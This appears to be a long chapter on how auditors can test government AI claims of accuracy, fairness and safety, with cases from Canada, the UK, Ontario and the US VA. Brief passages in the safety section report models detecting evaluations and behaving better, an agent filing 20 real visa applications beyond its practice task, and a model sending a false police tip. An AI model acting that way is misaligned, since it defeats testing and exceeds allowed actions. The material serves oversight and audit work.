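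Test questions for a government chatbot should be a random sample of what people really ask, in their own words. On its *CRA's online chat services* page, the Canada Revenue Agency advises people to use complete sentences, ask about one topic at a time and avoid slang. An auditor would probably do all of this without thinking, but a worried taxpayer might not, so testing with an auditor's own questions could make the chatbot seem to serve the public better than it does.

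A chatbot can also score well overall while doing badly on one subject. The Canadian government has tested another chatbot, AI Answers, which covers many departments. The Canadian Digital Service (2025) published a breakdown of about 1,500 questions, of which 22% were about the tax agency's services and 42% about immigration. With that mix, a chatbot could answer 80% of tax questions and 98% of the others correctly and still score 94% overall. Auditors checking the tax answers would need a sample with enough tax questions in it.

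If a generative chatbot gives different answers to the same question, auditors should ask each question more than once. This shows how consistent the answers are, but asking six questions ten times each is not equivalent to asking 60 different questions.

### When the system changes after the test

In November 2025, a few weeks after the audit came out, the agency upgraded Charlie to a generative chatbot. The agency told parliament that tests before the release had shown an accuracy of "approximately 90%". Charlie's poor result in the audit can't refute that figure, because the auditors had tested a different system. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes the audited Charlie as rule-based. The generative version writes its own answers and covers more subjects.

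Public debate sometimes confused the two versions. The headline on Nardi's December article described Charlie in the present tense as "wrong most of the time", but the evidence was six questions put to the old version.

The date of the change isn't entirely clear. In briefing notes from October 2025, the Canada Revenue Agency said its "beta GenAI chatbot" had answered over 1.5 million questions between April and August that year. The November change may therefore have expanded a chatbot that many people were already using, or the agency may have counted both versions together. The auditors didn't publish the date of their test, so readers can't tell exactly where it fits in this history.

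The 90% figure isn't well supported either. It came from the agency's own tests before launch, when nobody knew how the public would use the new version. The agency said it could not determine exactly how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. That is true, but an estimate would be enough. Experts could estimate live accuracy to within three points by scoring about 400 answers, roughly the number the chatbot gave in an hour at the rate in the briefing notes. They should spread the sample over the year, since people ask different things before the filing deadline.

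The main obstacle may be a lack of records. In the chatbot's privacy notice, the agency promises not to store chat history, although it keeps conversations temporarily. Auditors who arrive a year later might have no conversations to sample unless the agency has saved some with the personal details removed.

When a system keeps changing, an accuracy test is useful later only if the auditors have recorded four things:

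- **The version.** This includes the model, its instructions and the documents it draws on. Charlie's answers could change because the agency edited a web page, even if nobody touched the model.
- **The date.** Tax rules change, so an answer that was right in March may be wrong in April.
- **The question set.** Auditors can put the same questions to the next version and see whether it improved. They should keep some of the questions secret, because an agency that knows them all can fix those answers and leave similar ones wrong.
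- **The scoring rule.** In the Canadian calls, 56% of the answers about benefits were accurate but only 33% were complete. Auditors also need to decide in advance how to score a chatbot that says it doesn't know, which is less harmful than a confident wrong answer.

Agencies should record the same details when they test their own systems. Canada.ca (2025) gives the dates of three trials of AI Answers, the number of questions in each, and the accuracy, which rose from 94% to 96.7%. It also names the underlying model, GPT 4.1, and reports that experts evaluated 30% of the 7,851 questions. These are the government's own figures, and part of the rise may have come from a different mix of questions, because the first trial ran on two web pages and the third on 112. But an auditor would have something to check, whereas the agency has offered nothing comparable for Charlie's 90%.

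A change in the scoring rule can be easy to miss. The tax agency has "rejigged standards for accuracy" since the audit, according to CFJC Today's *It's the first tax season since the CRA revamped its services* (2026). The new standards may be better, but if its staff's reported accuracy rises, auditors will need to rescore some old calls under the new rule to find out whether the answers improved.

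### When there is no single right answer

Some outputs are hard to classify as right or wrong. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reports that GCTranslate, the Canadian government's translation tool, made many errors in its first six months. Some translation errors are obvious, such as a wrong date or a missing "not". But two good translators will often translate the same sentence differently, so auditors can't mark a translation wrong just because it differs from a reference translation.

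Auditors could score the parts of a system's output that have right answers. For a summary of a benefit claim, they could check whether the names, dates and amounts are correct, and whether it leaves out a medical condition that the claimant mentioned. The same approach can catch errors in medical note-taking tools. These checks won't show whether a summary gives a fair impression of the claim, so experts would still need to judge that.

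Accuracy is harder to test for decisions that require judgement. Suppose two experienced officials independently assess 200 claims for disability support and agree on 160 of them, or 80%. If a supplier then says its system is 90% accurate, meaning that it agrees with one of the officials 90% of the time, the system may just have learned that official's habits. Before testing the system, auditors should measure how often qualified people agree with each other, and they should treat the disputed cases separately. A panel could discuss and decide these cases, but its decisions would be considered opinions, not facts like the date a tax return is due.

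If officials can't explain what a right answer would be, auditors should report that the accuracy claim has no clear meaning. They can still test whether the system gives the same answer when it receives the same input twice. But passing that test wouldn't show that the system is accurate, since it could make the same mistake every time.

### Comparing the system with the staff it replaces

A chatbot that is right 80% of the time may be an improvement if staff are right 60% of the time, and a step backwards if they are right 95%. Auditors therefore need to test both the chatbot and the staff, with the same questions and the same scoring rule. Ideally, scorers shouldn't know which answers came from staff.

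Such comparisons can easily go wrong, as one did in the Canadian audit. Hogan said that Charlie's 33% made it "a little more accurate" than asking an agent about personal taxes, according to CJME. But the agents' 17% covered only individual taxes, while Charlie's six questions were split equally among three subjects. When the three subjects are weighted equally, agents averaged about 42%, slightly better than Charlie. Charlie's score is too uncertain for either ranking to be reliable.

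Chatbots and staff also differ in ways other than accuracy. In 2024-25, callers who chose to speak to a member of staff waited 31 minutes on average, and the agency sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering that choice. A chatbot that is slightly less accurate than staff may still help someone who would otherwise get no answer. But a member of staff can ask what the caller means, and may notice that the caller has asked the wrong question.

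In many government systems, officials make decisions with the software's help. An accurate tool can make little difference if officials ignore it, and a poor one can do harm if they trust it too much. Auditors could randomly assign similar cases to officials with and without the tool, then compare how many each group gets right. This would cost more than sending questions to a chatbot, but it would test the decisions people actually receive.

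## Testing claims that a system is fair

An accuracy test produces one figure for everybody, so a system can score well and still make most of its mistakes on one group. To check a claim of fairness, auditors have to measure the system separately for each group and compare the results. They need to know who belongs to which group, and someone has to decide which comparison determines whether the system is fair.

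### Measures that can disagree

Suppose the housing ministry's rent-support tool handles 1,000 applications from tenants born in the country and 1,000 from tenants born abroad. It flags some of them for extra checks. Officials then check all 2,000, flagged or not, with these results:

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 100 | 200 |
| Applications the tool flagged | 100 | 200 |
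| Flagged applications with errors | 50 | 100 |
| **Selection rate** (share of all applications flagged) | 10% | 20% |
| **False positive rate** (share of error-free applications flagged) | 5.6% (50 of 900) | 12.5% (100 of 800) |
| **Precision** (share of flags that were right) | 50% | 50% |

The ministry and a tenants' charity could both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether the tool is fair. The ministry could call it fair because its precision is equal, meaning that a flag is as likely to be right for one group as for the other. The charity could call it unfair because the false positive rates differ. Among tenants who filled in the form correctly, those born abroad are more than twice as likely to be held up.

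The conflict comes from the arithmetic, not from bad programming. The false positive rate equals the share of errors the tool catches, times the odds that an application has an error, times the odds that a flag is wrong. For tenants born abroad, that is 0.5 × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.5 ÷ 0.5), or 12.5%. Because the tool catches half the errors in both groups and its flags are equally reliable in both, the group that makes errors more often must have a higher false positive rate. The ministry could equalise the false positive rates by flagging fewer tenants born abroad, but unless the tool also improved, it would catch a smaller share of that group's errors.

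Equal selection rates are the easiest to check, since auditors need only a log of who was flagged, but they are weak evidence of fairness. A tool that picked applications at random would have equal selection rates and equal false positive rates across groups, yet it would be useless for finding errors.

### Who chooses the measure

Equality law rarely specifies a statistical measure of fairness. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex. Broadly, it forbids direct discrimination and allows indirect discrimination only if the rule behind it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An auditor can conclude from this that a gap needs a justification, but cannot tell whether a gap between 12.5% and 5.6% is too wide.

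Choosing a fairness measure means deciding who is harmed by the tool's mistakes. Equal false positive rates protect honest applicants in the group with more errors, while equal precision means officials' time is equally well spent on each group. This choice looks very much like a policy decision, and audit offices generally may not question policy aims. A minister whose system fails a measure the auditors chose can accuse them of making policy. But if auditors accept whatever measure the ministry offers, the ministry can offer one that its system passes.

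Auditors can avoid most of this problem by asking which measure of fairness the ministry chose, when, and why. A ministry that never chose one had no basis for telling parliament that its system was fair, and auditors can report that without judging which measure is right. If the ministry did choose one, auditors can test the system against it and also publish the results on other measures, so that parliament can see who was worse off under the chosen measure, and by how much.

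### The UK's model for Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance, which they later repay, to live on until their first regular payment. Online applications for advances attracted fraud. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported around 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims over 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million, as Trendall (2026) recounts in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

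The Department for Work and Pensions responded with several new controls, including a machine learning model. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes how the model works. The department trained it on past claims to recognise those more likely to be fraudulent, and has used it to score new requests since May 2022. If a score is above a threshold, the department pauses the payment and a caseworker reviews the request. A person always makes the decision. Caseworkers don't know which requests the model flagged, and they also receive some that it scored as low risk.

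By 2023 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was running a fairness analysis every week because of some evidence of bias towards older claimants, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. But in early 2024 a minister told parliament that screening for bias "has not identified any areas of concern", in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament.

An internal analysis from February 2024, however, found statistically significant disparities in whom the model flagged and in what happened to them. It found these for every characteristic it covered, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned this only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law (Computer Weekly, *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). The department had left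 the results out of its annual report, saying that publishing them would make the model less effective against fraud. It told readers instead that there were no "immediate concerns of discrimination".

MPs on the Committee of Public Accounts asked for the results in January 2025 and got a private briefing in June. In July the department published a new analysis, covering requests from April 2024 to March 2025. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares each group with a reference group, which has a value of 1:

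| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

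People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but the older group made up only 0.1% of the data and is unusual, so this difference means little.

Under the department's chosen standard, a result is good if the two ratios are consistent, meaning that the model flags a group more often only if its flags on that group are also right more often. By this standard, the model did badly for claimants over 45 and for non-UK nationals. The department promised to retrain it, but said there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept it running.

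The figures for non-UK nationals in the housing ministry's table are a real example of the conflict. Flags on non-UK nationals were about as reliable as flags on UK nationals, so the model roughly passes on precision, but it flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often. If fraud is rare in both groups, an honest non-UK national was also more than twice as likely as an honest UK national to face extra checks.

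The department's standard seems too lenient in the case of couples. The department rated the result for couples as good because both ratios were below 1, but a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single claimant. Suppose the model flags 10% of single claimants and 40% of those flags are right. Out of 10,000 single claimants, it would wrongly flag 600. Out of 10,000 couples, it would flag 830 and be wrong about 750 of them. So couples could be flagged less often overall but wrongly flagged more often. Checking whether this happened would require the actual rates, and the department's tables give only ratios.

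It also argued that the model does little harm, because flagged claimants whose requests were approved waited a median of one extra day. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and it leaves out honest claimants who gave up or whom a caseworker wrongly refused.

Much about the model is still secret. The department withholds even the model's name and version from its official transparency register entry, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Trendall counted 17 fields with redactions, and Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks from the public. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since fraudsters who knew what raises a score could avoid a high one. Secrecy about the fairness results is harder to justify, because the department published a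 full set in 2025 and still considers the model effective.

### What the National Audit Office said about it

Secrecy of this kind is a good reason to have auditors, who can read what the public can't. The National Audit Office first covered the model in detail in its *Report on Accounts* (2023). According to Tech Monitor, the office warned of an "inherent risk" that the algorithm would be biased towards selecting vulnerable people or protected groups.

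The following year's report was less informative. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2024) explained why the department was withholding its fairness results, then relayed the department's view that they gave no cause for concern when considered alongside the safeguards. The auditors did not mention checking this view. Yet the internal analysis from five months earlier had found disparities in every characteristic it examined. The department could still have been right, because its view depends on how much weight the safeguards deserve. But MPs would have learned far more if the report had said whether the auditors had read the analysis and what it found.

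The October 2025 value-for-money report was much better. By then the results were public, and the National Audit Office, still using the department's own fairness figures, said directly that the model was over-referring older claimants and non-UK nationals. It pointed out that flagged claimants have to find and supply extra evidence, a burden that falls disproportionately on these groups. It also reported that the model had saved an estimated £4.4 million in three years and that the department couldn't say what it had cost.

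The National Audit Office's latest *Report on Accounts* (2026) doesn't mention the model. The model saves a million or two pounds a year, which is too little to matter in the accounts of a department that overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion in 2025-26. Fairness needs its own audit, because a system can affect a great many people with little effect on the accounts.

Other bodies may rely on what auditors write. In August 2026 the IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that IMA staff saw classified material and were satisfied that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. They were also pointed to a National Audit Office report on the department's accounts, but the IMA doesn't give the report's year. If it was the 2024 report,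 part of the assurance was a statement by the department that its auditors had repeated.

The IMA concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2025 figures, although they cover all non-UK nationals, not only EU citizens. Even without nationality as an input, a model can flag foreigners more often by using details that tend to go with nationality, such as a short record in the benefits system. The department may have improved the model by August 2026. It had promised to retrain the model, and in July it wrote to MPs about the model's effectiveness (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026).

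### Ontario's identity checks

Auditors in the Canadian province of Ontario had an easier question to answer because they could use an existing government requirement. The province's AI directive says ministries should choose products trained and tested on representative data.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) applied this to the Document Verification Service, which the province bought to let people prove their identity online. Users take a live video of themselves smiling or moving their head. The software compares their face with their identity document and checks that the video shows a real person. The government expects people to use the service later for social assistance and health programmes, so a wrong rejection could delay someone's access to money or care.

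The ministry had two test reports from the supplier. The first, from November 2022, covered 214 people, a group the supplier itself called "too small". The group was also not diverse enough to represent the population. The second, from February 2023, tested whether the software could detect attempts to fool it, for example with a photograph. It covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry had not challenged either report. When the auditors finished their fieldwork in November 2025, the ministry had no plan for more representative tests or for monitoring bias after launch.

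This is a strong finding, and it required no access to the software. But the auditors didn't test the system themselves, so it could still be fair.

The ministry agreed with the recommendation to validate suppliers' tests. It said it had since launched the service in phases, tested it with diverse users and offered alternatives such as going in person. It also described a "layered approach" that relies less on suppliers' tests and more on approved data sources and strict controls on how AI systems behave. The auditors had not verified any of this and will return to it in two years.

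People who are wrongly rejected can go to an office instead, which limits the harm, at least for those who live nearby. The approved data sources seem more relevant to a chatbot than to software that compares faces. The reply doesn't include how many people the ministry tested, which groups they came from, or how often the system rejected people in each group.

### How many people a comparison needs

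Auditors need far more people to compare two groups than to estimate one overall rate, because both estimates are uncertain. If p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates, the number needed in each group is about:

7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives the test a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (the power).

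| True error rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |

If Ontario's supplier had split its 214 people into two equal groups, it could have reliably detected only a large gap in rejection rates, such as 10% against 24%. A minority that makes up 5% of the population would have had only about 11 people in the test. Even if the system had accepted all 11, its true rejection rate for that group could have been as high as 28%.

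Random sampling is an inefficient way to study a small minority. Suppose a group makes up 5% of applicants and has a 12% error rate, compared with 10% for everyone else. Auditors would need a random sample of about 43,000 people to detect the difference. They could use a much smaller sample if they deliberately selected extra people from the minority. But even with unlimited data on everyone else, they would need about 2,100 people from the minority, and some groups have fewer members than that among a programme's applicants.

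These numbers also include only the people the measure covers, which for precision means the people the system flagged. If the rent-support tool flags one application in ten, a sample of 3,800 flagged people from each group requires 38,000 applications from that group.

Large benefit systems have the opposite problem, because with so much data even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. The British department awarded 1.4 million advances in a year, so it also applied the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio is notable only if it falls below 0.80 or above 1.25. This convention doesn't establish whether a gap is harmful. Error rates of 12% in one group and 10% in another give a ratio of 1.2, which passes, but if 100,000 people in the first group apply, the gap means 2,000 extra mistakes.

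### When nobody has recorded who is in which group

Auditors can't test whether a system treats a group fairly if the records don't show who belongs to that group, however large the sample. Agencies often don't record ethnicity or disability, because the information is sensitive and they don't need it to handle a case.

The British department asks Universal Credit claimants optional questions about their protected characteristics. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people answered, and too few of the claimants flagged by the model did. Of the nine protected characteristics, it tested only age, which it could calculate from dates of birth. Its results for couples and for people reporting an illness are not substitutes for results on marriage and disability, because an unmarried couple can claim together and many illnesses don't meet the legal definition of disability.

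The department had good reason to be cautious. Suppose 60% of flagged claimants answer the question about disability, and 10% of those say they are disabled. The true share among all flagged claimants could be anywhere from 6%, if nobody who skipped the question is disabled, to 46%, if they all are. A 70% threshold doesn't solve this, because with 70% answering, the range is still 7% to 37%.

Amnesty International, in evidence quoted by Trendall, argued that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". This is too strong, because the department could still get some of the missing answers. The simplest way would be to contact a random sample of the people who didn't answer, explain why the question matters and ask again. Even a few hundred replies would show whether these people differ much from those who answered the first time.

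Auditors can also get the missing information elsewhere, though each method brings its own errors:

- **Linked statistics.** A statistics agency matches the benefit records to a census or health records and returns only totals for each group. The link fails more often for people who move frequently or whose names have several spellings, and they may be the people the auditors are most worried about. Old census answers can also be out of date, particularly on disability.
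- **Proxies.** Auditors estimate each person's ethnicity from their name or postcode. The mistakes usually hide a gap. Suppose a system wrongly flags 20% of a minority and 10% of everyone else, the minority is a tenth of applicants, and the proxy classifies 80% of each group correctly. Most people it labels as belonging to the minority don't, so a gap of ten percentage points would look like a gap of about three.
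- **Recruited testers.** Volunteers state their own characteristics and then use the system. This suits identity checks like Ontario's, since anyone can hold a phone up to their face. But people who volunteer may have better phones and more patience than the average user. It suits benefit claims less well, because testers would have to invent their circumstances.

Auditors should take a large gap found with a proxy seriously, unless the proxy's errors are connected to the system's decisions, but they learn much less from finding no gap. All of these methods are unlikely to be accurate enough to show whether a small gap exists, so for important systems the agency would do better to collect the data properly, with safeguards, before launch. Buyers can also ask suppliers for evidence on bias, which Ontario did not do when it selected medical note-taking tools.

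### A biased model, biased checks or biased officials

When auditors find a gap between groups, they still have to work out its cause. The model may misjudge one group. The records behind the model may be misleading because officials were biased in choosing which cases to check. Or officials may treat people differently once a case reaches them.

Suppose 50 in every 1,000 rent-support applications contain errors, whether the tenant was born in the country or abroad. For years, officials checked 300 of every 1,000 applications from tenants born abroad and 100 of every 1,000 from the others, picking them at random within each group. Per 1,000 applications, they found 15 errors in the first group and five in the second. A model trained to predict recorded errors could learn that tenants born abroad are three times as likely to make them. The Dutch police's crime forecasts carried the same risk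 because they relied on police records.

Auditors can detect this if the records include every check, not just the errors. Dividing errors by checks gives 5% for both groups. But if officials chose which applications to check because they looked suspicious, the comparison is unreliable, and auditors need a random sample of cases to measure how common errors are. The British department already sends caseworkers a random sample of requests that its model scored as low risk. If that sample is large enough, auditors could use it to estimate how often the model misses fraud in each group.

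Biased officials are harder to detect, because the outcomes in the records are the officials' own decisions. The British department counts a flag as right if a caseworker refused the advance. If caseworkers were too quick to refuse non-UK nationals, perhaps because they didn't recognise foreign documents, the model's flags on those claimants would look more reliable than they were. So the finding that flags were about equally reliable for both groups is reassuring only if caseworkers judged both groups alike. Hiding the model's flag from caseworkers stops them from deferring to it, but doesn't remove their own assumptions.

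Auditors can establish from outcomes alone that a system and the officials who use it treat groups differently, but usually not whether the system or the officials are responsible. To separate the two, they could ask experienced reviewers to decide a sample of cases again without seeing the first decision or the claimant's nationality. They could also give officials files that are identical except for the claimant's nationality. Neither test requires access to the model.

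The right remedy depends on the cause. The British department planned to retrain its model, and it feeds caseworkers' decisions back into the training data. Retraining should help if the old model had misread the evidence, but if the caseworkers' decisions were biased, it would reproduce that bias in the new model.

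## Testing claims that a system is safe

Comparing a system's error rates for two groups can take thousands of cases, but testing a claim that it is safe can take hundreds of thousands, because the failures that matter most are rare. These failures also vary a lot. A benefits chatbot could reveal a claimant's medical details, encourage someone to harm themselves or help a fraudster fill in a form, and auditors learn little about the others by testing for one. A system can also fail in ways that no test covers because nobody has thought of them yet.

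### The rule of three

Suppose auditors put 300 questions to a chatbot and none of the answers is dangerous. That doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so auditors can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (A two-sided confidence interval would have 3.7 in place of 3.)

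| Trials without a failure | The failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Canada's tax chatbot answered more than 1.5 million questions in five months, so even if "under 1%" of its answers had been dangerous, there could have been about 15,000 dangerous answers. A rate of one in 100,000 would have meant about 15, but to support a claim of that rate, auditors would need about 300,000 trials with no dangerous answers, or about 474,000 with one. An expert who took ten minutes to score each answer would need around 30 years of full-time work to score 300,000.

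Auditors can use another AI model to score the answers, which makes large tests affordable, but they have to allow for its mistakes. If the scoring model misses one dangerous answer in five and flags none in 300 trials, auditors can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about 1.25%, compared with 1% if the scoring were perfect.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent, so rewordings of the same question don't count as separate trials. It doesn't cover people who are trying to make the system fail, because they don't choose their questions at random. For these cases, auditors need to know how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards, not how often an ordinary user runs into a failure.

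### General-purpose models and agents

The housing ministry bought its rent-support tool for one job, so auditors know what to test. But staff find their own uses for a general-purpose model, and the buyer may not know about them. The supplier can also change what the model does. When inspectors reviewed two chat tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, neither could search the web. The department has since reported that one now can. A test of the earlier version would not have covered the risk of the tool repeating bad medical advice from a website.

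Some models also show signs of detecting when they are being evaluated. A model that can detect a test may behave better than usual during it, so a good result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, can fail in even more ways. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that the AI company Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on the State Department's website and submitted it. Over two separate months, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

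An auditor writing tests for a form-filling agent would probably not have thought of that one. But auditors can check what an agent can access, which is much easier than predicting what it will do. If the housing ministry says its agent can draft payments but not send them, auditors can log in with the agent's account and try to send one. If the bank's system refuses, they have good evidence for the narrow but useful claim that the agent can't send payments, whatever the model does.

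### Chat tools in veterans' health care

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its clinical staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, that they may use with patient information. The department's inspector general, who audits it from within but independently of its managers, first warned of a potential risk to patients in VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) presented the full findings in June.

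The inspectors read policies and meeting minutes, interviewed leaders and sorted 135 prompts, or instructions to the tools, that staff had shared in an internal app. They classified 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. These prompts show that staff were preparing to use the tools for patient care. VA couldn't measure how much of the tools' use was clinical, and the prompts can't be used to estimate it, because people who share prompts are probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

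VA had not classified either tool as high-impact, so the safeguards for high-impact AI did not apply. Its AI leaders compared the tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text, such as a draft entry for a patient's medical record. VA did classify another product, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact. It listens to appointments and drafts notes, and staff were asking the chat tools to do similar work. VA's rules for Ambient AI Scribe include testing before launch and monitoring afterwards.

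The inspectors did not test what the chat tools wrote. For error rates, they relied on a published study of AI-written clinical notes. In that study, Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination (false or invented content) rate of 1.5% and classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. VA's tools could be more or less accurate than those in the study. The inspectors based their account of the safeguards around Ambient AI Scribe on documents and interviews. They established that VA had left out safeguards it considered necessary for a similar product, but not how often its chat tools were wrong or whether they had harmed anyone.

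The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence, then checked its output against the originals. VA expects doctors to check summaries of a patient's history in the same way.

### Why "no known harm" is weak evidence

VA OIG also searched the system that staff use to report medical errors and near misses. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year, according to an official, and the inspectors found none that mentioned AI.

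This offers little reassurance, because the reporting system had no category for AI and VA could not identify which records AI had helped to write. The official responsible for AI at VA's patient safety centre said staff might file a report according to what happened to the patient and never mention the tool. For example, a doctor who prescribes the wrong dose because of a faulty AI summary may report only the wrong dose.

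If staff recognise AI's role in one in ten of the harmful errors that AI contributes to, and report one in ten of those they recognise, each error has a 1% chance of being reported as an AI error. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, finding no reports is compatible with up to about 300 such errors.

Reports can also arrive late. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer recounts that the company didn't detect this until late September and told the police in early October, so in August it could truthfully have said that it knew of no such incident. Companies may also hesitate to write candid reports because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to show what the company knew and when.

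After these incidents, the White House's AI task force declared that immediate disclosure of incidents was "not optional" for AI companies. It didn't explain how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Later that month, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. They ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause of each incident and share information about near misses. If a supplier has promised to follow these practices, auditors can check whether it does, but the practices wouldn't help anyone find a bad summary in a patient's file.

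Auditors can test whether an agency's incident reports are reliable. At VA, they could ask clinicians to look for serious errors in a random sample of AI-drafted notes, then check how many of those errors had reached the reporting system. If the clinicians found 20 and staff had reported none, the absence of reports would be very weak evidence that the tool was safe. Auditors can also trace several reports to see whether anyone investigated them and changed the tool.

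VA now plans to add an AI category to its reports. If the number of AI incidents then rises from zero, it will most likely be because reporting has improved. It would be a pity if such a rise discouraged managers or MPs elsewhere from asking about AI incidents.

### Reviewing the argument for safety

Engineers in some industries have to write a safety case, which explains why they believe a system is safe enough for a particular use and sets out the evidence and assumptions behind that belief. Auditors can ask an agency that uses AI for a safety case, then test the assumptions that matter most.

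Suppose the housing ministry argues that its letter-writing assistant can't mislead tenants because an official reads every letter before it goes out. The argument works only if officials notice mistakes. Auditors could plant errors in 60 draft letters and count how many the officials catch, while making sure that none of the errors reaches a tenant. If the officials catch 45, a quarter of the errors would have got through, and the ministry needs another safeguard. VA's leaders also emphasised individual users' responsibility, and a similar exercise with clinicians would show how much protection this provides.

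A safety case should also state how much risk is acceptable. Without that, auditors can't tell whether they need 300 clean trials or 300,000. GAO found a gap of this kind when it examined AI risk assessments that federal agencies had sent to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The agencies oversee critical infrastructure, such as water and energy, and had to assess the AI risks in each sector by January 2024, according to GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024). GAO compared 17 assessments with six things a risk assessment should do:

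| Activity | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identified uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identified potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identified ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Matched those to the risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

None of the 17 evaluated the level of risk. One reason was that DHS's guidance did not require agencies to fully measure how likely an attack was or how much harm it could do. The agencies also had only 90 days to complete their first assessments. GAO noted that DHS had since made improvements.

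The audit examined documents, and it is more reliable about what they left out than about what they included. For example, an assessment could get full marks for identifying uses of AI and still have missed an important one. The audit also covered risks to infrastructure across the economy, so it doesn't show whether the AI that DHS itself uses is safe.

### Relying on other people's tests

Audit offices can't run every test themselves, but their standards let them use other people's work on certain conditions. Under the Yellow Book, auditors who rely on other auditors must get evidence of those auditors' qualifications and independence, and decide whether the scope, quality and timing of the work suit the new audit. They must make sure any specialist they use is competent, and assess that specialist's independence. The international standards for financial audits also require auditors to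 evaluate an expert's methods, assumptions and source data.

Auditors who want to use existing safety tests of an AI model can start with the supplier's system card, a document in which the developer describes the model's tests and known risks, or with an evaluation by a government AI institute. Neither was written for an audit, but auditors can apply the same conditions to both.

| Condition | Supplier's system card | Government institute's evaluation |
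|---|---|---|
| Competence | Usually high, since the developer knows the model best | Depends on staff and budget |
| Independence | None, because the supplier is selling the model | Independent of the supplier, but not necessarily of the government whose claim is under audit |
| Scope | The model in general, not the ministry's version with its own instructions and documents | Often a few serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks |
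| Methods and data | The supplier chooses what to publish | May be secret, though auditors may have a legal right to them |
| Timing | The version at release | The version the institute received |

A system card is therefore a form of self-attestation, even if it is long and technical. GAO has cautioned that the effectiveness of developers' common safety practices, including their standard tests, "may not be fully known". Auditors can reasonably give more weight to the weaknesses a supplier admits than to its reassurances, since it has little reason to invent weaknesses. If the card describes a failure that would matter in the ministry's use, auditors can ask officials what the ministry did about it. If an official has never read the card, auditors can report that as a finding.

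The American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Two unnamed former officials said the White House had asked the institute's staff to report to it informally. The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration also planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House.

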